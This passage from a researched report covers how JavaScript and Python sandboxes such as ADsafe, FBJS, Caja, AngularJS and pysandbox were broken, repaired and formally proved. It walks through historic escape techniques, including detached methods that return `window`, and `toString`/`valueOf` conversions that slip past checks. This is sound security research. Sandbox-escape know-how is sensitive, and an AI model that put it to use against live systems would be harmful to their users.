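All other objects counted as unvetted, including the page's `document` object and everything the site's scripts later created. In the second phase, the browser loaded the real page and watched for any script that stored an unvetted object on a vetted one. Each such link was "suspicious" because it gave the guest access to something ADsafe's designer had not examined. A script at the end of the page stopped the recording.

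A suspicious link is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a function that returns its argument gives a guest nothing new. The researchers therefore read the source code of the exposed functions, searching first for text such as `eval` and `return this`, and tried to write an ADsafe-approved guest that could exploit one of those functions. They stopped at the first success on each site, and the manual work took only hours.

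They found suspicious links on 53 of the 90 sites (59%) and wrote working exploits for 33 (37%). In every exploitable case they examined, the guest could run any script with the full authority of the host page. The average site had 16.2 suspicious links, but the number varied widely. The following breakdown is based on their counts for individual sites and their finding that all but one of the sites with 20 or more links were exploitable.

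| Suspicious links on the page | Sites | Exploitable sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 0 |
| 1 to 19 | 30 | 11 |
| 20 to 72 | 23 | 22 |

The exception in the last group was tagged.com, a social network whose 44 suspicious links led only to data, not functions. The New York Times had 61 suspicious links and was exploitable, and Yahoo's home page had none.

No attacker had used these flaws, and the study does not suggest that the sites were insecure as they stood. Finifter (2010) explains in *Talk Notes* that they would have become vulnerable if they had hosted ADsafe advertisements. The researchers chose the 90 popular sites for their complex code and because an attack on any of them would affect many people, so the sample does not represent the whole web.

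For the sites tested, however, 37% is a lower bound. The researchers might have overlooked a way to exploit a function, and a page could have added more links after the recording stopped. They also mistakenly left numbers and Booleans (true or false values) out of the inserted guest, although ADsafe permits both, so the browser could have missed methods that a page added to those types.

### A harmless-looking string function

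On People magazine's site, people.com, a single suspicious link was enough to let approved code reach objects it was meant never to touch. The link led to a method called `right`, which the site had added to the prototype of all strings. `right` took a number and returned that many characters from the end of the string, so `"Magazine".right(3)` would give "ine".

If the string was already shorter than the requested length, the method returned the whole string with `return this`. A developer reviewing the site would have had little reason to object, since `this` was the string whenever the site's own code called the method normally. But a guest could detach the method, as FBJS guests had detached Facebook's library functions, and then `this` was `window`, the global object. Finifter and colleagues showed that a guest could obtain that object by calling the detached method with a large enough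 number.

Only one branch of `right` was dangerous, and the programmer seems to have written it to save a little work. The other branches returned either an empty string or a piece of text that `right` had first converted to a string, and neither could expose `window`. No one writing a property blocklist could have anticipated the problem, because `right` is an ordinary word and another site might use the same name for a safe function.

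Twitter was exposed because it used the Prototype library, which gave strings a method that ran any scripts in their text. That was safe as long as only Twitter's own developers chose the text. Prototype's developers had never expected untrusted code to call the method, and every site that used the library would have had the same problem if it hosted ADsafe advertisements.

The publishers could have removed such methods, but Finifter gives two reasons not to rely on that. A publisher that found one advertising network's rules too restrictive could switch to another, and a developer could reintroduce dangerous methods with any update to the site. Developers can now check for such additions with ESLint, a code checker whose *no-extend-native* rule disallows extending built-in types. The rule's stated purpose is to keep one part of a program from breaking another's assumptions, and it does not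 contain guest code on a page whose developers ignore it.

### Blancura

The researchers preferred to change the guest's language so that publishers would not have to edit their pages. Their subset, Blancura, replaced ADsafe's blocklist of property names with an allowlist. Every property name in a guest's code had to begin with a prefix based on the unique identifier that ADsafe already required for each advertisement.

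Under this rule, a guest must write something like `obj.BLANCURA_GUEST1_foo` instead of `obj.foo`. If the host page adds a `right` property to all strings, the guest cannot name it, because `right` lacks the prefix. Blancura uses ADsafe's existing library calls to apply the same rule to names computed at runtime. The verifier needs no information about the host page as long as the page does not use the guest's prefix, and none of the 90 sites used it.

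The prefix also hides useful built-in functions, such as `indexOf`, which finds the position of one piece of text inside another. Once its designer has examined one of these functions, Blancura's library makes the function available again by also storing it under a prefixed name.

Finifter and colleagues built Blancura by changing 43 lines of ADsafe's verifier. They kept the change small so they could rely on the public review ADsafe had already received. Any program Blancura accepts is also a valid ADsafe program, so Blancura should be at least as safe. Finifter adds the condition that Blancura's own library must not give guests anything dangerous.

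Advertisers would not have to type the prefixes, because the researchers wrote a translator that added them to existing ADsafe programs. The translator made no changes to a program that already had the right prefixes. Each advertising network could therefore check an advertisement by running the translator on it and confirming that the output matched the input. The longer names had no measurable effect on speed, but imitating some properties of page elements added overhead.

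The researchers thought the same approach would work for Dojo Secure, Jacaranda and FBJS. But one of them, Weinberger (2012), observed in a thesis titled *Analysis and Enforcement of Web Application Security Policies* that web developers had adopted few of the tools researchers had proposed for enforcing security policies.

Blancura also left an acknowledged gap. The prefix rule governs names that the guest writes or computes, but implicit conversion still calls `toString` by its unprefixed name. If a host page had replaced that method with a vulnerable function, a guest might trigger it and escape. Among the 90 sites, only Facebook had replaced such a method, and the researchers found no way to exploit its version.

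A smaller leak came from the loop that lists an object's property names. A guest could use it to see names that the host had added to a prototype, or to detect other guests on the page by their prefixes. The researchers kept the loop because banning it would have broken existing ADsafe programs, and because none of the sites they tested stored sensitive names on prototypes.

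## Why did checks on names and values miss?

Implicit conversion, which Blancura did not control, also defeated checks inside ADsafe's own library, even on pages that had added nothing to the shared prototypes. In 2011, Politz and colleagues reported three flaws in the version of ADsafe then in use. A guest could get past a filter on style settings by passing an object instead of text, JSLint accepted forbidden property names in quotation marks, and a function that looked up styles did not check which property it was reading. The researchers found the flaws with a type checker, a program that compares code with a description of the values it may handle. Crockford acknowledged and fixed all three.

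### A value that changed after the check

Politz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function, `safeDiv(x, y)`, that should divide one number by another but never by zero. It tests `y != 0` and, if the test succeeds, returns `x / y`. This works for numbers, but a JavaScript caller can pass any kind of value. If `y` is an object, the engine calls its `valueOf` method to get a number for the comparison, then calls it again for the division. The caller can write that method to return 1 the first time and 0 the second. The function then tests 1 and divides by 0, although `y` refers to the same object throughout.

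ADsafe had this flaw in `style`, a method that widgets call to change the appearance of their page elements. A style setting can include a web address from which the browser loads a file, so the method searched the value for "url" and stopped with an error if it found it. This worked for strings, but if the value was an object, the engine called its `toString` method once to get text for the search and again when the browser applied the style. The object could return a harmless word the first time and a web address the second. In Firefox, a widget could use this to load a JavaScript file that JSLint had never inspected.

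Crockford knew that implicit conversion was dangerous. The library tested the types of guest values in many places, and JSLint tried to stop guests from defining `toString` or `valueOf`. But `style` had no type test, and the guest in the researchers' demonstration had its own `toString` method despite JSLint.

The fix was a new function, `string_check`, that stops with an error unless a value is a string. It uses JavaScript's `typeof` operator, which reports a value's type without converting it and so runs no guest code. A JavaScript string can't change once it exists, so the browser receives the same text that the filter searched. The library now calls `string_check` in 18 functions. The researchers did not consider the other functions exploitable, but those functions could have behaved unexpectedly without the check.

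The same flaw affected ADsafe's allowlist of page elements that widgets could create, which included paragraphs but not scripts. Maffeis and his co-workers found that the function for creating elements looked up the requested name in the list and then passed the original value to the browser. Each step converted the value separately, so an object could supply an approved name for the lookup and "script" for the browser. The list was correct, and making it stricter would not have helped.

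### A gap inside a single expression

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In the classic example, a program checks that it may open a file, and another process replaces the file before the program opens it. That attacker has to act at the right moment. An attacker in a JavaScript sandbox does not need lucky timing, because implicit conversion makes the engine run the guest's code between the check and the next operation. A programmer might not expect this, since scripts on a web page normally take turns.

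The gap can open even within the expression `o[key]`. Maffeis and colleagues list the steps that the engine follows:

1. It evaluates `o`.
2. It evaluates `key`.
3. If the value of `o` is not an object, it converts it to one.
4. If the value of `key` is not a string, it converts it to one.
5. It looks up the property with that name.

FBJS replaced `key` with a call to `idx`, so its check ran during step 2. `idx` converted the value to a string to compare it with the blocklist, but it returned the original value, which the engine converted again in step 4. An object could therefore supply a permitted name for the check and a forbidden one for the lookup.

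Facebook tried to prevent this by having `idx` reject objects, but Safari's scope objects passed the test. In Firefox, Internet Explorer and Opera, `window` would have passed too, although guests had no way to obtain it for this purpose. Rejecting objects also stopped harmless programs from using them as property names, a restriction Maffeis and colleagues considered unnecessary.

They proposed moving the check to step 4. Their rewriter replaces `key` with code that evaluates it once, saves the result, and gives the engine a new object with a `toString` method written by the host. When the engine calls it, this method converts the saved value to a string and compares the string with the blocklist. It returns that same string or, if the name is forbidden, the harmless name "bad". The guest's own conversion method may still run, but its result can't change between the check and the lookup.

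The researchers also give a shorter version, which converts `key` to a string immediately and returns that string if it passes the check. This is just as secure, but it can change how a harmless program behaves because it converts `key` before step 3 instead of after it. It also tries an object's `valueOf` method before `toString`, while a property lookup does the reverse. Neither difference matters in the most common case, when `key` is already a string or a number.

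Maffeis and colleagues found a flaw similar to Facebook's in a research system called Lightweight Self-Protecting JavaScript. The flaw in that system has since been repaired.

### Forbidden names in quotation marks

In JavaScript, an object's property names can appear with or without quotation marks, so `{ width: 300 }` and `{ "width": 300 }` produce the same object. JSLint was supposed to reject names that started with an underscore, but it mistakenly allowed them in quotation marks. A guest could therefore create an object with a property called `__nodes__`, the name ADsafe's library used for the property that held its direct references to page elements.

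This let the guest make a counterfeit Bunch, though not read the library's own references. The library's methods read `__nodes__` from whatever object they received and treated its contents as page elements. They did not check who had created the property, because Crockford relied on JSLint for that. A guest could therefore fill `__nodes__` with fake elements that had the guest's own methods. Politz and colleagues showed that the library could then call one of those methods and pass it a real page element, from which the guest could reach `window`.

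This time the check missed because JSLint examined how the name was written in the guest's source code, while the engine used the name itself, which was the same with or without quotation marks. No value changed between the check and the use.

JSLint also accepted `__proto__` and other forbidden names in quotation marks. The researchers did not investigate whether guests could use these names to escape, but setting them had effects that the library was not designed to handle. The mistake was easy for Crockford to correct once he knew about it.

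A guest could also make a counterfeit Bunch without relying on JSLint's mistake. Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues reported another ADsafe flaw in their 2011 paper, *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs*. According to Politz and colleagues, the function that registered add-on libraries stored each one under a name its caller supplied, without checking the name. A guest could use it to set `__nodes__`. Even a perfect rule about names in object definitions would have missed this, because the function received the name as an ordinary value.

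### A style lookup with no name check

The third flaw that Politz and colleagues found was in `getStyle`, which lets a widget read an element's current style. The method checked that `this` was not the global object, then got a style object from the browser and returned whichever property the widget had named. Crockford expected names such as "color", but the widget could also request the style object's `__proto__` property. ADsafe already had a function for rejecting dangerous names, `reject_name`, but `getStyle` did not use it.

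The widget would receive the prototype that the page's style objects shared. That alone was not enough to escape the sandbox, but the widget could replace the prototype's built-in methods and so interfere with the host page or any other widget that changed styles through JavaScript. Crockford added a call to `reject_name` in `getStyle` and other methods.

Even after the repair, widgets could still communicate, despite ADsafe's promise that they could not. Crockford himself pointed out a simpler way: one widget could attach data to a built-in function, such as an array method, and another could read it there. A check on names would not help, because the new property could have a harmless name. Crockford withdrew the promise. Caja had avoided this problem by freezing shared objects.

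A missing name check is easy to overlook even in a small program. Taly and colleagues imagine a host that lets a guest add entries to a log but not read it. The host keeps the log in an array and gives the guest one function that adds an entry at the end and another that stores an entry at a chosen position. Neither function returns the array, but the second accepts any property name, not just a number. The guest can use it to replace one of the array's methods, and when the host's code next calls that method, the guest's replacement receives the whole log as `this`.

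### Why code review did not catch these flaws

ADsafe's library was much longer than that example, though still small compared with Caja. Its 1,800 lines contained about 50 run-time assertions, 40 type tests, five pattern-matching checks on text, and 60 calls to browser functions that act on the page, or roughly one check or sensitive call for every 12 lines. Politz and colleagues thought the code followed good JavaScript practice, but found that the number of checks made it hard to review. For each sensitive call, a reviewer has to work out which guest values can reach it and whether the earlier checks examined the same values the browser will use.

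A reviewer also cannot judge the library's functions one at a time, because they are safe only if guests cannot pass them certain values. JSLint, a separate program with many rules unrelated to security, enforced some of those restrictions. It had no formal specification, so only its code fully defined which programs it accepted. The quoted-name flaw was especially hard to see because the mistake was in JSLint, but its consequences appeared only in the library's handling of `__nodes__`.

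Caja's outside reviewers had complained that it lacked a map of its invariants, the conditions that must always hold. For ADsafe, such a map could have stated that only the library may create a `__nodes__` property and listed every way a guest might try to create one. Quoted names and the registration function would both have belonged on that list. The reviewers also wanted documentation of Caja's trusted computing base, the code that must work correctly for the sandbox to be secure. They called this necessary for "reviewability and confidence".

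Politz and colleagues concluded that the ADsafe bugs they found were mistakes in code meant to work around JavaScript's peculiarities, "not deep design errors". They said these peculiarities could confuse even very experienced programmers, and their own paper contains an example. Its explanation of `safeDiv` uses the comparison `y != 0`, which converts an object to a number, but the printed program uses `y !== 0`, which does not. With `!==`, the engine would convert the object only once, during the division, so the attack printed beside the program would fail.

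Reviewers would also have to repeat their work whenever the library changed. Crockford added several new Bunch methods while the researchers were studying ADsafe, and each one gave guests another function to call with unexpected values.

Crockford's offer of a plate of shrimp had given outsiders a reason to look for flaws. The offer apparently dates from September 2007, when Crockford sent a mailing-list message that Lerner and Krishnamurthi (2013) cite in their slides. After the report on quoted names, Crockford conceded, "I do believe that I owe you a plate of shrimp". Two of the researchers, Politz and Guha, received all seven shrimp dishes available at a restaurant.

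Taly and colleagues found their flaw in ADsafe after "several years of scrutiny and even automated analysis". Caja's developers were still finding inadequate argument checks five years later. Reid (2016) reported in *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31* that an optional wrapper for a Google loading function "did not sanitize its arguments sufficiently". On pages that used the wrapper, a guest could call any function reachable through the global object's properties, but could not pass it any arguments. The harm depended on which functions the host page had.

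## Can a language subset be proved safe?

Review and testing missed flaws in ADsafe, FBJS and Caja for years. Several of the researchers who found those flaws were trying to prove that no guest program could ever escape. Such a proof can cover every program a checker would accept, but no checker can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can always decide correctly whether a program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

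Suppose a guest performs a long calculation and then reads `window`. The guest is harmless only if the calculation never ends. A checker that could always distinguish harmless guests from harmful ones could also determine which calculations end, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. So a sound checker that always gives an answer must reject some harmless guests.

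Designers of safe subsets work around this limit by having the checker examine a program's text rather than its behavior. The checker can always determine whether the text contains something specific, such as the word `eval`. A person then proves, once, that all programs without it behave safely. Maffeis and colleagues used this approach for the fixed set of properties that JavaScript accesses implicitly. No tool can determine exactly which of these properties an arbitrary program will access, so the researchers assumed that any program might access them all.

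### What checks, monitors and rewriting can enforce

James Anderson set the standard for such proofs in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor had to resist tampering, check every access, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. ADsafe's library failed to check every access because `getStyle` skipped the name check.

Even a perfect monitor that watches a program run and stops it just before a forbidden step can enforce only some rules. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that these are all safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at a definite moment. "Never read `secret`" is a safety property, but "eventually respond to every click" isn't, because a program that hasn't responded yet still might. Such a monitor also can't enforce a general ban on leaking information. Whether an output reveals a secret depends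 on what the program would have done if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run.

Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Schneider compared monitors with static checks and rewriting in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). A static check can enforce a policy if and only if some procedure always correctly decides whether a program obeys it. A rewriter must turn every program into one that obeys the policy, and if the original already obeyed, the new version must behave equivalently. The rewriter doesn't have to determine whether the original obeyed. As a result, rewriting can enforce any policy that a static check can, as long as some program satisfies it, and also some policies that monitors can't.

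One of their examples is a program that must not be able to detect whether a secret file exists. Requesting a list of files is not a violation in itself, so there is no obvious point at which a monitor should intervene. A rewriter can replace the request with one that returns a list without the secret file. FBJS similarly gave guests `null` in place of `window`.

These results describe what each technique can do if its checks work as intended. The JavaScript proofs had to establish that the checks do work, which depends on the details of the language.

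### Three subsets: Jt, Js and Jg

Maffeis and Taly based their proofs on a formal description of JavaScript's third edition that runs to about 60 pages of plain text. Its rules describe how a program moves from one state to the next, where a state consists of the objects in memory, the current scope and the code still to run. To prevent guest code from doing something, they found the rules that made it possible and removed every construct that could lead to those rules. They created three subsets this way and proved by hand, for each one, that no program written in it could reach the rules they had ruled out.

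| Subset | What it removes | What Maffeis and Taly proved |
|---|---|---|
| Jt | `eval`, `Function`, `constructor`, two methods that test for properties, computed access such as `o[key]`, the `in` test, and loops over property names | A guest accesses only properties named in its own text or in functions already on the page, plus the fixed set that the engine accesses implicitly |
| Js | Everything that Jt removes, plus `this`, `with`, `valueOf`, `sort`, `concat` and `reverse` | No expression gives the guest a scope object, including `window`, and a host can safely rename the guest's variables |
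| Jg | Everything that Jt removes, plus `valueOf`, `sort`, `concat` and `reverse` | No expression gives the guest `window`, provided that `this` never does |

Jt makes a blocklist reliable. A guest can't access a forbidden name that is missing from both its own text and the functions already on the page, unless the engine uses that name implicitly, so a simple text search is enough to enforce the blocklist. But Jt doesn't keep variables separate from properties. In a top-level program, `this.x = 42` sets the variable `x`, so a guest could change another guest's variable by using its name as a property. Jt therefore suits a page with one guest and a library whose names all begin with a reserved symbol, but not a page with several guests.

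Js solves this problem by removing every way to get hold of a scope object. A host can then add a different prefix to each guest's variables, as Facebook did, without changing what the guest does. The theorem assumes that the new names are unused and that the host does not rename built-ins such as `Object` and `toString`. Facebook's FBJS did rename `toString`, so a bare call to `toString()` stopped working there.

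Jg brings back `this` and `with`, because much object-oriented JavaScript depends on `this`. Renaming can now break a guest program, since in some browsers the guest can still reach the scope object of a `catch` block or a named function. Renaming adds a prefix to variables but not to properties, so a program that stored a value on that object as a property and read it back as a variable would fail. Maffeis and Taly considered such programs unusual.

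The most visible drawback of all three subsets is the loss of computed access. Programmers can still read an array entry by writing `a.slice(n, n + 1).pop()` instead of `a[n]`, which copies the entry into a new array and takes it out of there. Maffeis and Taly admitted that this was slower and might annoy programmers. They also cited a study by Livshits and Guarnieri of 8,379 small web and desktop applications. Computed access appeared in 6.5% of those written for Microsoft's Windows Live and 16.4% of those written for Google, while `eval` appeared in 0.4% and 4.7%. Banning both would therefore not have affected most of these applications.

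The theorems assume a page that contains only the language's built-in objects, so the host has to account separately for any code it adds. They also apply to the language standard, and Maffeis and Taly left a detailed study of how browsers depart from it to later work. The result for Jg also assumes that `this` never returns `window`. Maffeis and Taly argued informally that Facebook's `ref` function satisfied this assumption, but they had not yet proved it.

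### Capability safety and authority safety

Guests that can't access `window` may still be able to affect each other. FBJS guests could exchange messages by attaching properties to a built-in function they shared, and a malicious guest could exploit the same weakness to take over the page. *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, 2010) reported these flaws and set out general conditions under which guests can't interfere with one another.

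Their central idea is authority, an upper limit on everything a piece of code might read or write. Authority can change while a page runs. If two guests share a list and one adds an object to it, the other may gain access to that object. A language is authority-safe if it satisfies two conditions:

- Running one piece of code can change another's authority only if the first can write to something that the second may read.
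- Any authority that the second gains was already within the first's authority, or concerns something newly created.

In such a language, a host can settle the question before any guest runs, without predicting what the guests will do. Suppose guest A will run before guest B. If A has no authority to write to anything B may read, and neither has authority over anything forbidden, the researchers' theorem guarantees that A won't affect B and that neither will touch anything forbidden.

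Capability safety is a stricter condition, based on the object-capability model that Caja followed. It limits a guest's authority to what the guest can reach from the references it holds. Beyond the references that existed at the start, a guest can make one object refer to another only if it could already reach both, or if it created one and could reach the other. Maffeis and colleagues proved that every capability-safe language is also authority-safe.

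They also found a language that appeared to be authority-safe without being capability-safe. It is also called Js but differs from the earlier Js. It permits `this` and computed property names, with run-time checks on both, and makes the properties of built-in objects read-only. Its programs can name global variables, so what a guest can do depends on what the page stores under those names. In a capability system, only the code determines which references it holds. The researchers proved this Js authority-safe, which was enough to isolate guests.

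The proof of capability safety covers the core of Cajita, Caja's smaller dialect. Cajita excludes more of JavaScript than Js does. Guest code can't use `this`, `with` or global variables, and can't treat functions as objects with properties. Every property access goes through one of two library functions, `getPub` for reading and `setPub` for writing. The theorem holds if these functions meet certain conditions. For example, `getPub` must never return `eval`, and `setPub` must change only the property it was asked to change.

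Maffeis and colleagues did not check whether Caja's real `getPub` and `setPub` met those conditions. Cajita had no formal specification, so they worked out its rules from Google's code and simplified them. They say their results concern the design of Cajita "rather than its current implementation". A mistake in the real `getPub` could therefore let a guest escape even though the theorem is true.

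The isolation theorem also relies on a simplified model of a web page, in which each guest runs once, from beginning to end, before the next one starts. On a real page, guests also respond to clicks and timers, so the first guest may run again after the second. The theorem does not directly cover that case.

### Checking the library under a stricter JavaScript

The proofs about Js and Cajita did not cover the trusted library, where many of the known flaws were. Taly and colleagues built a tool, ENCAP, to check whether a library could hand a protected object to a guest. It gives an imaginary guest access to the library and one empty variable, then checks whether any guest could store a protected object in that variable.

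ENCAP can't try every guest, so it analyzes a worst-case one that makes every possible link between the objects it can reach and calls every available function with every one of those objects. For each variable, the tool calculates a set of objects that the variable might refer to. To keep the calculation manageable, it ignores the order of statements and lumps together all calls to the same function. The resulting sets are often too large, but the researchers proved that they never omit an object the variable could refer to. So if the set for the guest's variable contains no protected object, no guest in the language they studied can obtain one.

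However, a warning from ENCAP may be a false alarm. Every method in Cajita's library passed its result through the same `freeze` function, and ENCAP mixed up those results, producing many false alarms. ENCAP worked better on ADsafe's library, analyzing about 1,700 lines in less than six minutes and finding the flaw in the function that registered add-on libraries. After the researchers fixed the flaw, ENCAP verified that the library kept the page's `document` object from guests.

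That result applies to SESlight, a restricted language based on strict mode from JavaScript's fifth edition. SESlight programs can't obtain scopes as objects or alter built-in objects. Code that calls `eval` must list in advance the outside variables that the evaluated code may use. These rules made the analysis practical. No browser ran SESlight, so the researchers wrote a script to imitate it in browsers that supported strict mode, but they had no proof that the imitation was faithful.

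### The Widget type and the ADsafety theorem

Politz and colleagues wanted to verify ADsafe for the browsers of the time, which ran the older version of JavaScript. Their type checker works out from the source code which type of value, such as a number or a string, each expression can produce. They defined a type called Widget, later renamed Untrusted, for every value a guest may handle.

The Widget type includes numbers, strings and the other simple values. It includes objects that expose none of the blocked property names, hold only Widget values in their other properties and inherit only from approved prototypes. It also includes functions that accept any number of Widget values and return a Widget value. It does not include `window` or page elements.

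The researchers gave every library function that guests can call the same type. Each function must accept any Widget values as arguments, return a Widget value, and allow for `this` being `window`, because guests can detach a method and call it as a plain function. If a function returns `this` without first ruling out `window`, the type checker reports an error, because `window` is not a Widget value. This rule would have caught the ADsafe wrapper that returned `this`, and the checker did report an error when the researchers ran it on that version.

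They used these pieces to prove what they call the ADsafety theorem. If every expression in a guest has type Widget, the ADsafe library passes the type checker, and the library has finished setting itself up, then every expression in the guest still has type Widget after each step, however long the guest runs. So the guest never holds a page element. It also can't load new code, because the model gives no type to `eval` and similar functions, and allows the browser's timer to accept only functions, not strings, which it would run as code.

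Most type systems also guarantee that a program won't stop with certain errors, but the researchers dropped that guarantee. A guest that tries to call a number as a function stops without doing any harm.

The theorem covers only part of what Crockford had intended ADsafe to guarantee.

| Intended guarantee | Result |
|---|---|
| Guests can't load new code | Proved, under the theorem's assumptions |
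| Guests can't obtain page elements directly | Proved, under the theorem's assumptions |
| Guests can't affect the page outside their own block | Not proved |
| Guests can't communicate with each other | False, and withdrawn by Crockford |

The researchers did not prove that guests stay within their own block. To do so, they would have had to verify how JSLint checks the identifiers in a guest's HTML, which their tools did not model. They would also have had to verify the library's check for the edge of the block, which they weren't sure their types could express.

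In terms of authority safety, the claim about communication failed because one guest could write to a shared built-in function that another could read. Politz and colleagues add that they could not have verified the claim even if it had been true, because their types track which values a guest can hold, not what information passes between guests. They would have had to extend the types considerably to track both.

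### What the ADsafety proof assumed

The two guarantees that Politz and colleagues proved rest on several assumptions. The weakest is that the host page has added nothing to JavaScript's built-in prototypes. The researchers accepted this assumption as part of Crockford's definition and did not try to remove it. The proof therefore would not have protected the popular sites for which Finifter and colleagues wrote working exploits.

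The theorem applies to guests whose expressions all have type Widget, but ADsafe's users relied on JSLint to approve guests, so the safety claim also assumes that JSLint approves only guests of that kind. JSLint had no specification, so the researchers tested whether it agreed with their type checker on ADsafe's sample widgets, which both should accept, and on bad programs they had written themselves. The tests exposed the flaw with names in quotation marks, but they couldn't rule out another program that JSLint would wrongly accept. A host could avoid this problem by replacing JSLint with the type checker, and could then also accept some harmless programs that JSLint rejects for reasons of style.

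The library was not fully verified either, because the type checker could not handle eleven of the library's 1,800 lines. Some belonged to a function that ADsafe provides for guests but never uses itself, and the rest made up `reject_name`, the function that decides whether a property name is forbidden. Many of the library's other checks depend on `reject_name`. The researchers specified what the function does, and the type checker used that specification without verifying it. If the specification was wrong, the proof could be invalid even though the rest of the library passed.

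They also had to rewrite parts of the library before the type checker would accept it. They added seven name checks, copied the check for `window` into each of 48 methods, and reorganized the list of permitted page elements. The verified code therefore differed from Crockford's, though ADsafe's sample widgets behaved as expected with the altered library, which is good evidence that the changes were harmless.

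Finally, the proof relied on a description of the browser. The researchers wrote about 500 lines of types for the browser features that ADsafe uses, drawing on what they and others knew about which functions were dangerous. The description also assumed that ADsafe had set up the page correctly. In older versions of Firefox, for instance, some array methods could return `window`, so ADsafe replaced them when it started. The type checker verified the replacements but not that ADsafe installed them. The researchers suggested running ADsafe in a browser to confirm that it did.

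### When the language or browser changes

A proof of this kind can support the claim that no guest that passes a particular check can obtain a particular object, provided the browser and page match the proof's description of them. Someone still has to inspect the page, the unverified code and the description of the browser. That description can become wrong even if nobody changes the sandbox.

Browsers added getters and setters to the language, for example. These let a programmer attach a function to a property, so that reading `o.p` runs the function. Code that was harmless under the third edition could therefore run a guest's function at a point where the proof assumed nothing would happen. Maffeis and Taly proposed removing from the subset any construct that a browser treats differently from the standard. FBJS and ADsafe blocked the getters and setters of the time by banning names that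 began with an underscore.

Even a change that makes the language safer can invalidate a proof. Taly and colleagues describe a function that uses `this` to delete a secret from the global object before returning whatever the secret's name refers to. Under the older rules, a plain call sets `this` to the global object, so the function removes the secret if the property can be deleted. Under SESlight's stricter rules, `this` is undefined, so the same function skips the deletion and returns the secret.

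The ADsafety theorem still described the third edition of JavaScript when Politz and colleagues published the longer version of their work in 2014. Browsers had by then moved to the fifth edition, which is incompatible with the third in some unusual cases. The proof would also break if a newer browser gave all strings a method that returned `window`, just as it would if a host page did so.

A proof is much easier to repeat when it is mostly automated. When Crockford added methods to ADsafe's library, the researchers only had to label each one with the standard type and run the checker again, which took about 20 seconds. But a person still had to notice when the browser changed and update the 500 lines that described it.

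## Can a leaky restriction be patched until it holds?

Most sandboxes have not been proven secure. Their maintainers fix each escape after somebody finds it, then release a new version. If a sandbox has a finite number of gaps, this should eventually close them all. Developers tried this for years with AngularJS, pysandbox and vm2, and from December 2025 with n8n. The AngularJS team and pysandbox's developer gave up. vm2's maintainer also gave up but resumed work two years later, and n8n changed the kind of sandbox its servers use by default.

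### AngularJS

AngularJS was Google's framework for building web applications. Developers wrote each page as an HTML template with small expressions in double curly braces, and the framework replaced each expression with its value. The expressions resembled JavaScript, but a sandbox limited what they could do, so they could not use `window`, for example.

The developer normally wrote these expressions. An outsider could supply one only if the application put text from its users into a template before AngularJS processed it. Stripping the HTML from that text did not help, because an expression needs no HTML tags. In an application with this mistake, only the sandbox kept the outsider's expression from running arbitrary JavaScript, so researchers tried to break the sandbox.

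Google's bug-bounty team, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, gives a short history of these bypasses in *AngularJS expression sandbox bypass*. Mario Heiderich found an early one that used the `constructor` property, and version 1.2.0 fixed it. Gareth Heyes found another that replaced a built-in string method the framework relied on, and version 1.5.0 fixed it. Other researchers found several more, which the AngularJS team also fixed. The page then presents a newer bypass by a member of the bounty team.

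In September 2016 the AngularJS team announced in *Angular 1.6* (2016) that it would remove the sandbox, and version 1.6.0 followed on December 8. The team explained in its note on the change that "developers kept relying upon it as a security feature", although it had never been one. The official guide had said the sandbox was meant to keep applications well organized, since expressions that touch `window` make an application brittle. The team also expected the removal to make the framework faster, smaller and easier to maintain.

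The bounty team argued that even a perfect sandbox would not have been enough. Expressions need access to the application's data because their purpose is to display it. An attacker who can run an expression can therefore read that data and change the application's state without touching `window`. The Angular documentation cites Plunker, an application where a researcher had demonstrated such an attack. For this reason, Google pays for a report of an injected expression even if the finder can't break out of the sandbox.

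AngularJS therefore shows less about patching than the number of bypasses suggests. The team could have closed every gap and still not protected an application that let outsiders write expressions. Sites that stayed on an older version kept its sandbox and any remaining gaps. Thompson (2022) announced in *Discontinued Long Term Support for AngularJS* that Google had ended support for every version at the end of 2021.

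### pysandbox

The Python programmer Victor Stinner intended pysandbox as a security boundary and hoped to make it part of Python. He took the idea from a developer called Tav, who had written a small sandbox and challenged Python's core developers to break it. They quickly broke it, but Stinner thought the approach was worth continuing and released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010.

The sandbox ran the guest code in a new, empty namespace, so the guest began with none of the host's names. According to *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011), it used an allowlist for Python's built-in functions and a blocklist for object attributes, Python's equivalent of properties. Stinner also connected it to a chat bot that ran any Python code people typed into a French-language channel, and visitors used the bot mainly to look for escapes.

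They and others found them. Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, lists the flaws and what it took to repair them.

| When | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three months after release | A guest could alter the table of built-in functions and so replace functions that the sandbox relied on | Block common ways of removing entries from any table |
| Just after that repair | Another method could alter the same table | Block that method |
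| Seven months later | A known bug let guests crash Python, and the time limit could not interrupt some long calculations | Block an attribute and remove the time limit |
| Late 2013 | A function for compiling code could reveal files on the disk through its error messages | Block the function by default |
| Late 2013 | The record of an error led back to the host's global names | Block three attributes |

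Participants in a security challenge found the last two in less than a day. Stinner repaired both, then declared the project "broken by design" in November 2013. Other developers had already said so, but Stinner had to "experience it" himself to be convinced.

The first of Stinner's two reasons was the amount of code that had to be correct. Nobody designing the compiling function had thought of it as a way to read files, so a list of functions that open files would not have included it. Any part of Python's core might offer a similar indirect route, and two of its main directories contained more than 126,000 lines of C, in which a single mistake was enough for an escape.

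The second reason was that the repairs had made the sandbox nearly useless. Guests could no longer delete an entry from a table, which ordinary Python programs do all the time, and hosts could not pass them arbitrary objects. Stinner judged pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. Hosts could not turn off the protections they found inconvenient, because the sandbox needed all of them.

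A designer who repairs a restricted language by forbidding one more feature each time may therefore make the language useless before blocking every escape. The pysandbox project page still carries Stinner's advice to run Python inside a sandbox rather than build a sandbox inside Python. Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, replied that only sandboxes provided by the operating system could be even remotely trusted.

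### vm2

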